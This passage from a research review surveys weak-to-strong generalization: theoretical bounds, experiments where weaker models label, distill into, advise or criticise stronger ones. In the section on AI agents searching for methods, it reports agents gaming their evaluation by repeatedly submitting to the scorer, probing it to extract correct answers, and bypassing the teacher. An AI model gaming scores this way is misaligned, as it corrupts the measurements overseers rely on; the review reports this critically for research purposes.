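A later paper, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examines what the student must bring to the training. In its mathematical model of a hard task, a student that starts from random weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, and so does worse than a weak teacher. Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the right solution for further training to pull it closer. The bound on its error then falls before levelling off at

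7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ is the size of the training steps, G is the noise in them, μ is the strength of the pull towards the right solution and φ is a limit on the teacher's bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term. More weak labels do nothing for the second, and doubling the bias quadruples it. Since this is an upper bound, it does not prove that a student must stop there. In simulations, however, well-pretrained students did level off, and with very long training their errors crept back towards the teacher's.

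The researchers also tested 471 snapshots of two open language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained the snapshots to judge whether responses were helpful or harmless, using labels from teacher models with about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, including the first 15 or so of Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. Later ones did, and then scores stopped rising with further pretraining. The researchers attribute this plateau to errors in the teachers' labels. But the comparison varied only the student, so the plateau may also have occurred because further pretraining no longer helped on these two tasks.

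Pretraining isn't necessary for every kind of task either. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer stays random throughout training. For one idealised type of task, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. No student in this setting can improve faster than that. With other tasks or stopping times, the improvement may be smaller or disappear.

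In some of these models, limiting the student's training steps or the number of weak labels can help the student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a gain for students that train for fewer steps, because they never learn the finer part of the teacher's noise. In one case in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student improves only if the number of weak labels is between two limits, while in another, a wide enough student benefits from more labels. Adding weak labels and training for longer therefore does not reliably reduce the loss.

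### Abilities the teacher does not cover

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change, as it did with instruction-following in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a form of training on weak labels can preserve features that ordinary fine-tuning erases.

The paper's strong model is a two-layer network that scores responses by adding up their scores on several tasks. Each task depends on one feature and has its own group of neurons. Pretraining has only roughly located each feature. The weak teacher can score only one task, the target task. During training, the strong model generates inputs that mostly concern this task, the teacher scores them, and the strong model learns from a transformed version of the scores. Many of the neurons for the target task then line up with the right feature.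 The neurons for the other tasks barely change, provided that those tasks have more neurons than the target task, carry less weight in the total score, or both.

The ordinary fine-tuning in the comparison uses correct labels on inputs of every kind, which makes neurons for similar tasks turn towards the target feature and lose their own. In a simulation with two related tasks, weak-label training brought the successful target neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the target feature, where 1 is perfect, and left the other task's neurons at about 1.0 with their own feature. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the other task's neurons reached about 0.8 alignment with the target feature before the target neurons had finished learning.

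The stronger model more likely kept its capabilities because the inputs stayed on topic than because the teacher was weak. The two methods also use different inputs and treat the scores differently. The guarantee gets stronger as the teacher gets more accurate, and a perfect teacher used in the same way should preserve at least as much capability.

The proof also covers only the network's features, not its answers. Awano and Suzuki warn that a standard way of training the second layer would push the output weights for the other tasks towards zero. The network would then keep the features for those tasks but not use them.

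### When checking is easier than doing

The elicitation argument applies to supervisors that cannot reliably tell whether an answer is right. Sometimes a supervisor can check an answer it could never have found. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

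Formal proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker is a fairly simple program that can't do mathematical research, but it can verify every step of any proof written in its language, so it doesn't limit how good the strong model's proofs can be. The model does need extra computing, because it has to spell out steps that a mathematician would take for granted. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove.

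Tests do a similar job for software, but less completely. A small model can run 500 tests on a program it does not understand, but the program can pass them all and still leak passwords. One failed test reveals a fault, but ruling out every fault may take as much skill as writing the program.

Open-ended work may have no quick check. To judge a company's five-year strategy, a supervisor needs much of the knowledge that went into it, and the results will not be known for years. Suppose 60 per cent of a strong model's answers are good. A checker that accepts 90 per cent of the good answers and 20 per cent of the bad ones raises the share of good answers among those accepted to 87 per cent, but blocks a tenth of the good work. A checker that can barely tell good answers from bad might accept 55 per cent of the good ones and 45 per cent of the bad ones. It raises the share only to 65 per cent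 and blocks almost half of the good work. These problems could get worse if developers train the strong model to satisfy such a checker, since the model may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Assumptions that real models break

Convexity fails when developers fine-tune a whole neural network, because a single network of the same size usually cannot reproduce the average of two networks' answers. Training only the final layer avoids this problem, but Burns and colleagues got better results from full fine-tuning. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop the convexity assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* and still find that misfit determines the gap between teacher and student. Their result holds only on average, and only when the student comes close to a kind of averaged teacher.

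Developers also rarely train language models on squared error. They normally use cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. If they stop training early to prevent imitation, they also break the misfit bound's assumption that the student has reached the closest fit available to it.

Many of the other proofs concern linear models or two-layer networks, often with normally distributed inputs. Language models have dozens of layers, and text is not normally distributed. Language models' errors are also not independent noise, and a teacher and student trained on much the same text may well share some of them.

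It is harder to tell whether the student is capable of giving the correct answers. It seems plausible that a model that writes good code can also judge whether code follows a request, but nobody can check this for tasks beyond human ability.

Most of these results also assume that the student gets the same kind of inputs in use as in training, which is often untrue of deployed models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the change to unfamiliar data caused nearly all of the judge models' loss, and a bound on the loss from weak labels would not have covered it.

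## Experiments in which a weaker model trains a stronger one

Many of the assumptions in these proofs don't hold for real language models, so only experiments can show how much capability a student loses in practice. Burns and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

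For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) labelled language tasks for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the performance gap (a PGR of about 0.5). Larger students recovered more on language tasks, but in chess they recovered less from any given teacher, and students with the smallest teachers barely outperformed them. Results were worst in reward modelling, where students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student.

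The poor result on reward modelling matters for chatbots because companies use reward models to score replies in reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not clearly represent which reply people would prefer, which would leave little for weak labels to elicit.

The students may also have done well on language tasks because the questions had appeared in their pretraining data. To check this, the researchers had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures for a newer model that had learned only from unlabelled images. That student still recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the gap.

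### Training the student to trust itself

The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teachers' labels more often than the labels were correct, and they began to overfit to the errors before they had gone through the training examples once. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with a confidence loss, which changes the answer that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

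α sets the weight given to the student's own prediction, and researchers often use 0.5. If the teacher gives an answer a 30 per cent chance of being right and the student gives it 80 per cent, ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30 per cent. The confidence loss instead rounds the student's 80 per cent up to 100 and averages it with the teacher's 30, so the target is 65 per cent, which still favours the answer. The teacher can still lower the student's confidence in its answer but is much less able to reverse it.

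The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. Chess results improved with a different method, a chain of teachers in which the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

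EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen1.5, and an 8-billion-parameter student, Llama 3. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap to recover, but changes meant to improve the basic method mostly did not help reliably. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, yet the average gain could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Two other changes did not help consistently: using the student to relabel the training data for a fresh copy of itself, and removing the labels that fitted worst with the student's internal representations.

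EleutherAI estimates that its models were in the size range where the confidence loss also made little difference in OpenAI's experiment, so the two sets of results are compatible. The team also suggests that basic training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, part of the remaining gap comes from knowledge that the comparison copy gained from the correct labels, and no method of elicitation could close that part.

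Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student skip some of the teacher's labels altogether. They train a 14-billion-parameter student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, it learns from its own answer, and if not, from an adjusted version of the teacher's label. This method beat six alternatives on three sets of yes-or-no questions, but it still lost a good deal of accuracy:

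| Questions | Student trained on correct labels | With GPT-2 as teacher | Points lost | With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 93.4 | 83.3 | 10.1 | 90.6 | 2.8 |
| Short passages (BoolQ) | 89.9 | 68.6 | 21.3 | 83.4 | 6.5 |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 89.7 | 75.1 | 14.6 | 83.8 | 5.9 |

A better teacher removed between 60 and 72 per cent of the loss. The method also requires correct answers from another dataset for the student to learn what it knows. In the same experiments, the confidence loss could backfire. With GPT-2 as the teacher, it left the student at 62.2 per cent on BoolQ, below the teacher's 64.9, presumably because the student's initial answers were often wrong and the training reinforced them.

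### AI agents search for better methods

An experiment in which AI agents did the research produced much higher PGRs. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 train a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-4B-Base, with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was again to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

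One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, treats each label from the teacher as evidence that may be wrong. Before training, the student picks the better of two replies several times, under different prompts and with the replies in both orders. The average of these choices is its initial preference, and their variation shows how stable that preference is.

The next step estimates how often the teacher is right on different kinds of examples. There are no correct answers to check against, so the method finds the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels, given the student's predictions. It then combines each prediction with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher chooses reply B. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the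 time on such examples, the probability that A is better falls only to 73 per cent. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time, it falls to 31 per cent, so B is more likely to be better.

The student trains on these corrected probabilities, which should make it more accurate. Its new predictions then provide a better estimate of the teacher's error rates and a new set of labels. After two rounds, the student works without the teacher, so the method adds no computation when people use the model.

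Another method reached 0.93. It favours versions of the student that confidently choose the same reply regardless of the order in which the two replies appear, and it averages the answers of 16 separately trained students. Averaging usually improves accuracy by itself, so a fair ceiling would also average 16 models trained on correct labels.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports results for two of the methods on new tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial judgments, which were much poorer for code.

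Wen and colleagues also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Before training, the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The trial elicited those preferences in only one way, a forced choice between A and B, so it is weak evidence against the method. But it does not support the idea that a PGR near 1 on small models will carry over to large ones.

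The PGR of 0.97 is probably too high even for the small models. The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained many students with different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Suppose 100 such students differ only by luck, and their scores have a standard deviation of one point. The best will typically score 2.5 points above the average, but it would not keep this advantage on new questions. If the ceiling is 20 points above the teacher, this luck adds 0.125 to the PGR.

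Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified entries that bypassed the teacher in this way. The results on new tasks are better evidence than the PGR of 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. However, the researchers allowed the methods' settings to be retuned for each task.

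### Learning from a weaker model's worked solutions

A yes-or-no label gives a student model very little to learn from. A worked solution gives an answer and also shows a way of reasoning, which may be useful even if the solution contains mistakes.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* uses a weaker model to train a stronger one on mathematics problems. The teacher has 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. It solved 59.0 per cent of the problems in MATH, a standard test, while the 7-billion-parameter student solved 60.2 per cent before training. The student reached 80.2 per cent when trained by reinforcement learning, and 79.0 per cent when trained instead to imitate the teacher's solutions that had the correct final answer. Imitation closed 94 per cent of the gap between the teacher's score and that of the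 student trained by reinforcement learning, and the training was 25 times faster.

The remaining 1.2 points are a small loss, six problems out of 500, but a test of this size could easily miss a loss of several points. The result also depends on having an answer key to filter the solutions. When the student imitated all of the teacher's solutions, it reached only 71.2 per cent and recovered 58 per cent of the gap.

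Even solutions with wrong answers were useful, and a student trained only on them solved 70.2 per cent of the problems. It had probably learned to work through problems at length, since in one example training on the teacher's solutions tripled the length of the student's answer. Teachers that didn't do this were less useful, even when much larger. A 32-billion-parameter teacher with no training in step-by-step reasoning brought the student to 67.2 per cent, four points less than the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher did.

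If the teacher is too weak, training can make the student worse. The student's score fell from 60.2 per cent before training to 52.0 per cent after it imitated all the solutions of a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. The recovery measure does not show this loss because it starts from the teacher's score, which was only 32.2 per cent, so the student still counts as having recovered 41 per cent of the gap.

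### Copying what the teacher learned

Several methods from 2026 extend on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible word or word fragment at every step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student far more guidance than one label per answer would, but a student that matches the teacher perfectly can do no better than the teacher.

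*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary on-policy distillation from a weaker teacher can hurt a strong student. Before distillation, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3 per cent. Distillation lowered the student's score to about 50 per cent.

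Their alternative is to copy only what changed in the teacher during its own reinforcement learning. In its ideal form, the student ends up with probabilities proportional to

student's original probability × (teacher's probability after its training / teacher's probability before)^(1/α)

where a larger α keeps the student closer to where it started. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of writing "check" next from 5 to 15 per cent and lowered "therefore" from 40 to 20 per cent. A student that copied the trained teacher would still favour "therefore". If the student originally found the two words equally likely, the formula with α = 1 makes "check" six times as likely as "therefore", because one word's probability tripled in the teacher and the other's halved.

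This raised the student's score from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent. The same teacher also raised the score of another student, Qwen3-4B, from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, despite scoring more than 20 points lower than that student. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the first gain is about two extra problems per attempt, but both students also improved on the 2025 competition.

Feng and colleagues used a stricter comparison, applying the same reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter student. Training the small model and transferring the change did better than training the student directly for the same number of steps. The small model's run took 160 hours on 32 graphics chips instead of 320, and the transfer added about four hours on eight chips. The student might still have scored higher with longer direct training.

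The teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student writes text that the teacher would rarely produce. In one comparison, the student scored 48.8 per cent after training on responses of up to 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but 45.6 per cent when the limit was extended to 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later parts of long responses were too unfamiliar to the small teacher for its changes to be meaningful.

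In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add the difference between two weak models' predictions to the student's original predictions, then train the student to match the result. In one experiment, the weak models were a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, with the latter serving as the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter student's average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0 to 51.8 per cent. The teacher scored 48.8 per cent, and a student trained simply to copy it scored 46.5. In programming, the student scored 60.9 per cent, slightly below the teacher's 61.5.

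The two models can even be ordinary ones of different sizes. Using the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one raised the student's mathematics score from 17.0 to 23.0 per cent, although both models were worse than the student. However, the main results don't include an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the student's potential any of these methods recovered.

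Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, stop using the teacher as a target. The student learns by reinforcement learning from an automatic answer checker, and the teacher only affects the size of its steps. If *g* is the update that the checker's score calls for and *d* is the direction in which the teacher changed during its own training, the student's update becomes

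*g* + λ(*d* · *g*)*d*

The second term enlarges the part of *g* that lies along *d*, by an amount that depends on λ. It does this whether *g* points in the same direction as the teacher's change or the opposite one, so the student can also move away from the teacher faster. When *g* is zero, the update is zero, so the teacher cannot move the student away from a solution the checker supports.

With this method, students matched their teachers in 33 to 67 per cent fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, then surpassed them. Most of the supervision comes from the checker, so the method does not help with open-ended work that cannot be scored automatically.

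### When the teacher is on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the teachers worked on the kind of material they had been trained on, which is often unrealistic. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with a different scanner may start to misread images, and a model trained on the radiologist's labels will learn from those mistakes too.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weaker teacher models on ordinary photographs, then had them label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. Stronger student models learned from these labels and were tested on the same kinds of corrupted pictures. The students did worse than their teachers on 11 of the 19 kinds, although they had outperformed them with ordinary photographs. Unlike the judge models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, these students did worse because of their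 teachers' labels.

Jeon and colleagues propose using several teachers. The student first trains on examples on which all the teachers agree. Further training then adjusts the weight given to each teacher, without using any correct labels, and in most cases the most accurate teacher ends up with the most weight. The method improved on the best existing one by between 33 and 57 per cent, depending on the task. But it only works if at least one teacher performs adequately on the new material. If all the teachers make the same mistake, the student will be trained on that mistake from the start.

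A student model can also do well on average but make errors where the teacher is least able to help. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to judge which of two responses people would prefer, mostly on questions of harmlessness. They looked for cases in which the student was confidently wrong while the teacher was unsure. In their main analysis, they defined "confidently wrong" as giving the correct response less than a 25 per cent chance, and "unsure" as giving it a chance between 25 and 75 per cent.

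Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, these cases made up between 0.2 and 45.7 per cent of the student's errors. In all four comparisons with the same dataset and teacher, the share was higher when the student learned through reinforcement learning than through fine-tuning. Osooli and colleagues call such errors deception, but they measured only confidence, which doesn't show whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. They also describe the analysis as exploratory. Because the figures are shares of each student's errors, they don't show how many such errors it made.

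People who choose which answers to check by looking for doubt or disagreement are likely to miss these errors, because the student's answers show no doubt and the teacher lacks the knowledge to disagree.

### Skills outside the training task

The best evidence that the stronger model loses little capability comes from experiments where part of the supervision came from an answer key or automatic checker. When the teacher's labels were the only supervision, the losses on language tasks were often large. The best PGR in the Anthropic study comes from a test that the agents could effectively practise on. Nearly all of these experiments test the student only on the task it has just learned, so their PGRs would not show damage to other skills.

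Yu and colleagues are among the few who looked for such side effects. After training only on mathematics, their student improved from 38.9 to 56.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 26.3 to 27.0 per cent on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The student that simply copied the teacher also improved on GPQA, to 54.4 per cent, but fell to 25.9 per cent on IFBench. That drop of 0.4 points could easily be noise, so the results are mildly reassuring about both methods. However, the two tests don't cover most of what people use language models for, such as writing and long conversations.

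Whether a skill counts as lost also depends on which score is used for comparison. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 35.9 per cent on GPQA, a set of science questions, before training. After imitating a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's mathematics solutions, it scored 35.4 per cent, or 38.9 if the solutions were filtered for correct answers. Compared with the original model's score, these results show almost no harm. But reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the same student to 49.5 per cent, so imitating the weak teacher left it more than ten points below what it could have reached.

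## Experiments in which a weaker model criticises or advises a stronger one

A weaker model can also supervise by writing comments, which the stronger model reads along with its task and can follow or ignore. An adviser usually writes before the stronger model starts, and a critic writes after seeing a draft. In most of these experiments the stronger model's weights don't change, so bad comments can make an answer worse but can't do the lasting damage that training on weak labels can. Researchers can also easily measure how the stronger model performs unmanaged by leaving the comments out.

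### Learning to advise from the strong model's results

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train small open models to advise commercial models whose weights the researchers cannot change. The adviser is trained by reinforcement learning, without examples of good advice. It writes several pieces of advice for the same task, the strong model attempts the task with each one, and the adviser learns from the scores that a scoring rule gives the final answers.

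In the two-step design, the adviser reads the task and writes advice, then the strong model answers. In the three-step design, the strong model writes a draft, the adviser comments on it, and the strong model revises it. Having a draft to check makes the adviser's job easier, but it doubles the number of calls to the strong model. On long tasks, the adviser can keep commenting, for example after every five actions.

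The researchers used the three-step design for tax problems, in which a model must work out how much tax is due or refundable from a person's finances and the filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini solved 64.8 per cent of them alone, 52.0 per cent with comments from an untrained adviser, and 76.8 per cent with comments from a trained one. The same trained adviser raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent, although it had not been trained with GPT-5.2.

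The test had only 25 problems. One attempt at 25 problems can't produce a score of 64.8 per cent, so the figures must be averages over repeated attempts. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other tax problems. The comparison also doesn't include the strong model revising its draft without comments, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

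The software test used 49 issues from one Python library. The adviser received no reward if the strong model failed to resolve an issue, and a larger reward for success in fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone resolved 61.2 per cent of the issues in an average of 19.1 steps. An untrained adviser told to save steps cut the average to 13.7, but the share of resolved issues fell to 52.6 per cent. After the adviser was trained, the share returned to 61.2 per cent and the average was 14.4 steps.

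Training changed the advice. For a bug in a property called "statistics", the untrained adviser wrote a four-part plan with a guess at the fix, whereas the trained one told the agent to search the code for that word. Such advice saves time and leaves the diagnosis to the stronger model, so the adviser has fewer opportunities to be wrong.

An identical success rate on 49 issues is weak evidence of no loss. If the two arms had different outcomes on a fifth of the issues, a single run of this size could reliably rule out only losses of about 16 percentage points or more, though repeated runs would narrow that somewhat. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much the adviser reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps. The abstract puts the reduction at 24.6 per cent, but in the body the average falls from 31.7 steps to 26.3, which is 17 per cent. The higher figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5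 Flash.

An adviser helps less when the model already knows the subject. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of similarity to the correct translation. With the same adviser, GPT-5's score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8. On standard mathematics problems, an adviser trained for GPT-4o mini made no significant difference.

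Asawa and colleagues also tested whether advice unrelated to the task harms performance. They gave GPT-4o mini mathematics problems with advice from models trained to match users' preferences about the length of reviews or the style of worked solutions. Its accuracy was essentially the same as without advice. A similar check with a GPT-5 model found no visible decline in mathematics, translation or a coding test. Neither check was a non-inferiority test, so they could have missed a loss of a point or two.

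In one experiment, advice from a 3-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's Kalamang score from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model directly with reinforcement learning instead raised the score to 42.4, so advice achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement that direct training did.

### Larger tests and running costs

In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests of the same idea, with three training runs and an 8-billion-parameter adviser. The main test has 320 tasks in which a model must call software tools over several turns. They also tried the advisers, without further training, on four other sets of tool-use tasks.

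| Strong model | Tasks | Score alone | With untrained adviser | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Main test | 57.8 | 56.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Four other sets | 74.5 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Main test | 54.9 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Four other sets | 70.4 | 67.2 | 74.0 |

The harm from the untrained adviser on the main test was small and may be partly noise, but some of the averages include larger losses on particular tasks. For example, Gemini's score fell from 91.5 to 83.3 per cent on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. The adviser could have stayed silent at any turn, so the untrained model was evidently poor at judging when to do so.

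Agrawal and colleagues trained the adviser mostly on the moments when its advice could matter. For example, if an agent searches for flights competently but guesses the passenger's ID when booking, telling it to look up the ID would prevent a failure, but more detailed search instructions would not help. After a failed task, another model suggested what the adviser should have said at various points. The adviser then estimated how likely the strong model's actual response was with and without the original advice. The researchers trained on the suggested corrections where the two estimates differed a lot, and on those for moments when the adviser wrongly said nothing. With Gemini, this method scored 67.8 on the main test, compared with 62.9 when the researchers picked the same number of corrections at random.

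Advice also has to be worth its running cost. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) reports that a financial research agent built by his company, Samaya, met 56.6 per cent of the grading criteria on 220 questions with an 8-billion-parameter adviser and 52.9 per cent without one. With the adviser, the cost per question rose from $0.93 to $1.14 and the time from 214 to 257 seconds. A high-effort version of the agent without an adviser scored 56.0 per cent at $1.81 per question. That version also had better tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger budget, but it suggests that the adviser was a good use of the money.

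Koyluoglu trained the adviser to recommend the agent's usual strategy unless an alternative had scored higher on the training question. The adviser also tells the agent to fall back on its own exploration when needed. Specific advice worked better than general advice. In a separate test with a small shopping agent, a reminder to click every required option did not help, but naming the exact button did.

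### Why criticism may be easier than labelling

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic needs to know less than a model that labels training examples, which has to know the right answer, or a judge, which has to recognise it. The critic can point out that a solution ignores a condition or that a boundary case needs checking, and leave the stronger model to work out the correction. Similarly, a student might notice that the units don't match in a physicist's calculation, even if the student could never do the calculation.

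Jin and colleagues had a 3.8-billion-parameter critic comment on answers from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Phi-4 then revised its answers. With one attempt per question, its accuracy on difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) rose from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, it rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent. In another pair of models, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic solved only 40.0 per cent of a set of 60 competition mathematics problems itself, but its comments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems.

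To test how much a critique's quality matters, the researchers picked critiques from finished runs. They labelled a critique "best" if it had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "worst" if it had done the opposite. They then gave the chosen critique to Phi-4 with several different drafts. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of four final answers was correct.

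| Test | No critique | A new critique for each draft | Best critique reused | Random critique reused | Worst critique reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 74.8 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 68.2 |
| Following instructions | 72.3 | 84.6 | 86.0 | 83.0 | 81.6 |

On the science questions, scores were 6.6 points lower with a misleading critique than with none. On instruction-following, scores rose by more than nine points even with misleading critiques, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having the model reconsider its answer. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) did, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Critics trained on the quality of the revised answers did better than revision alone, while critics trained by another method did worse.

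Revision also requires running the strong model twice. When Phi-4 instead answers each science question twice, at least one answer is right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for a single answer revised after a critique. Two separate answers also do better on the mathematics problems, at 81.7 against 75.0 per cent. This comparison favours the unsupervised model, since someone would still have to pick out the correct answer. Even so, revision after a critique scores higher on instruction-following, at 72.1 against 68.0 per cent.

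### Training the strong model to need no critic

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received good criticism. The strong model wrote eight answers to each question, the weak model criticised them and the strong model revised them. A critique stayed in the training set only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance.

The strong model is then trained by on-policy distillation, with itself as the teacher. It learns to match, without the critique, the probabilities it produces with the critique in its context. The process then repeats with new answers, because the improved model makes different mistakes. The finished model works without a critic.

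Phi-4's average accuracy on instruction-following rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On 121 science questions, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent after six rounds of training, but fell to 39.3 per cent after ten. The 42.7 per cent score is the best of ten results on the same questions, so it probably overstates the gain.

The method also needs the correct answers to select the critiques. It therefore shows that a weak model's critiques can be good teaching material after the bad ones are removed, which is harder to do when nobody can grade the work. Like most experiments with weak teachers, these experiments did not test for damage to other skills.

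### How bad advice does its damage

If a strong model always recognised bad advice and ignored it, an adviser would cost only time and computing. The loss in quality comes from deference, when the strong model gives up good work because of a bad comment. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the balance as

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

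where *p* is the share of tasks the strong model fails alone, *r* is the share of those failures that the supervisor rescues and *d* is the share of successes that it ruins. The supervisor helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

Suppose a model working alone fails 10 per cent of its tasks, and a critic's feedback corrects half of those failures but turns 6 per cent of the successes into failures. The critic adds 5 percentage points to the success rate and removes 5.4, so the system does slightly worse than the model alone. As the strong model improves, it has fewer failures to correct and more successes to lose, so a critic that helps one generation of models could reduce the performance of the next.

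Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict when an agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, it could add a warning to what the agent read. On questions that require several pieces of research, these warnings cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0 per cent to about 36 per cent. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost only three or four percentage points from a starting rate of 70.3 per cent.

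The warnings helped when the model usually failed without them. In a simulated household, Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8 per cent of tasks alone and 8.6 per cent with warnings. Making the critic more than 20 times larger did not improve its predictions, probably because the training data were too limited. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before deployment, to estimate how often its warnings turn failures into successes and successes into failures. A sample of that size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but not a loss of a few percentage points.

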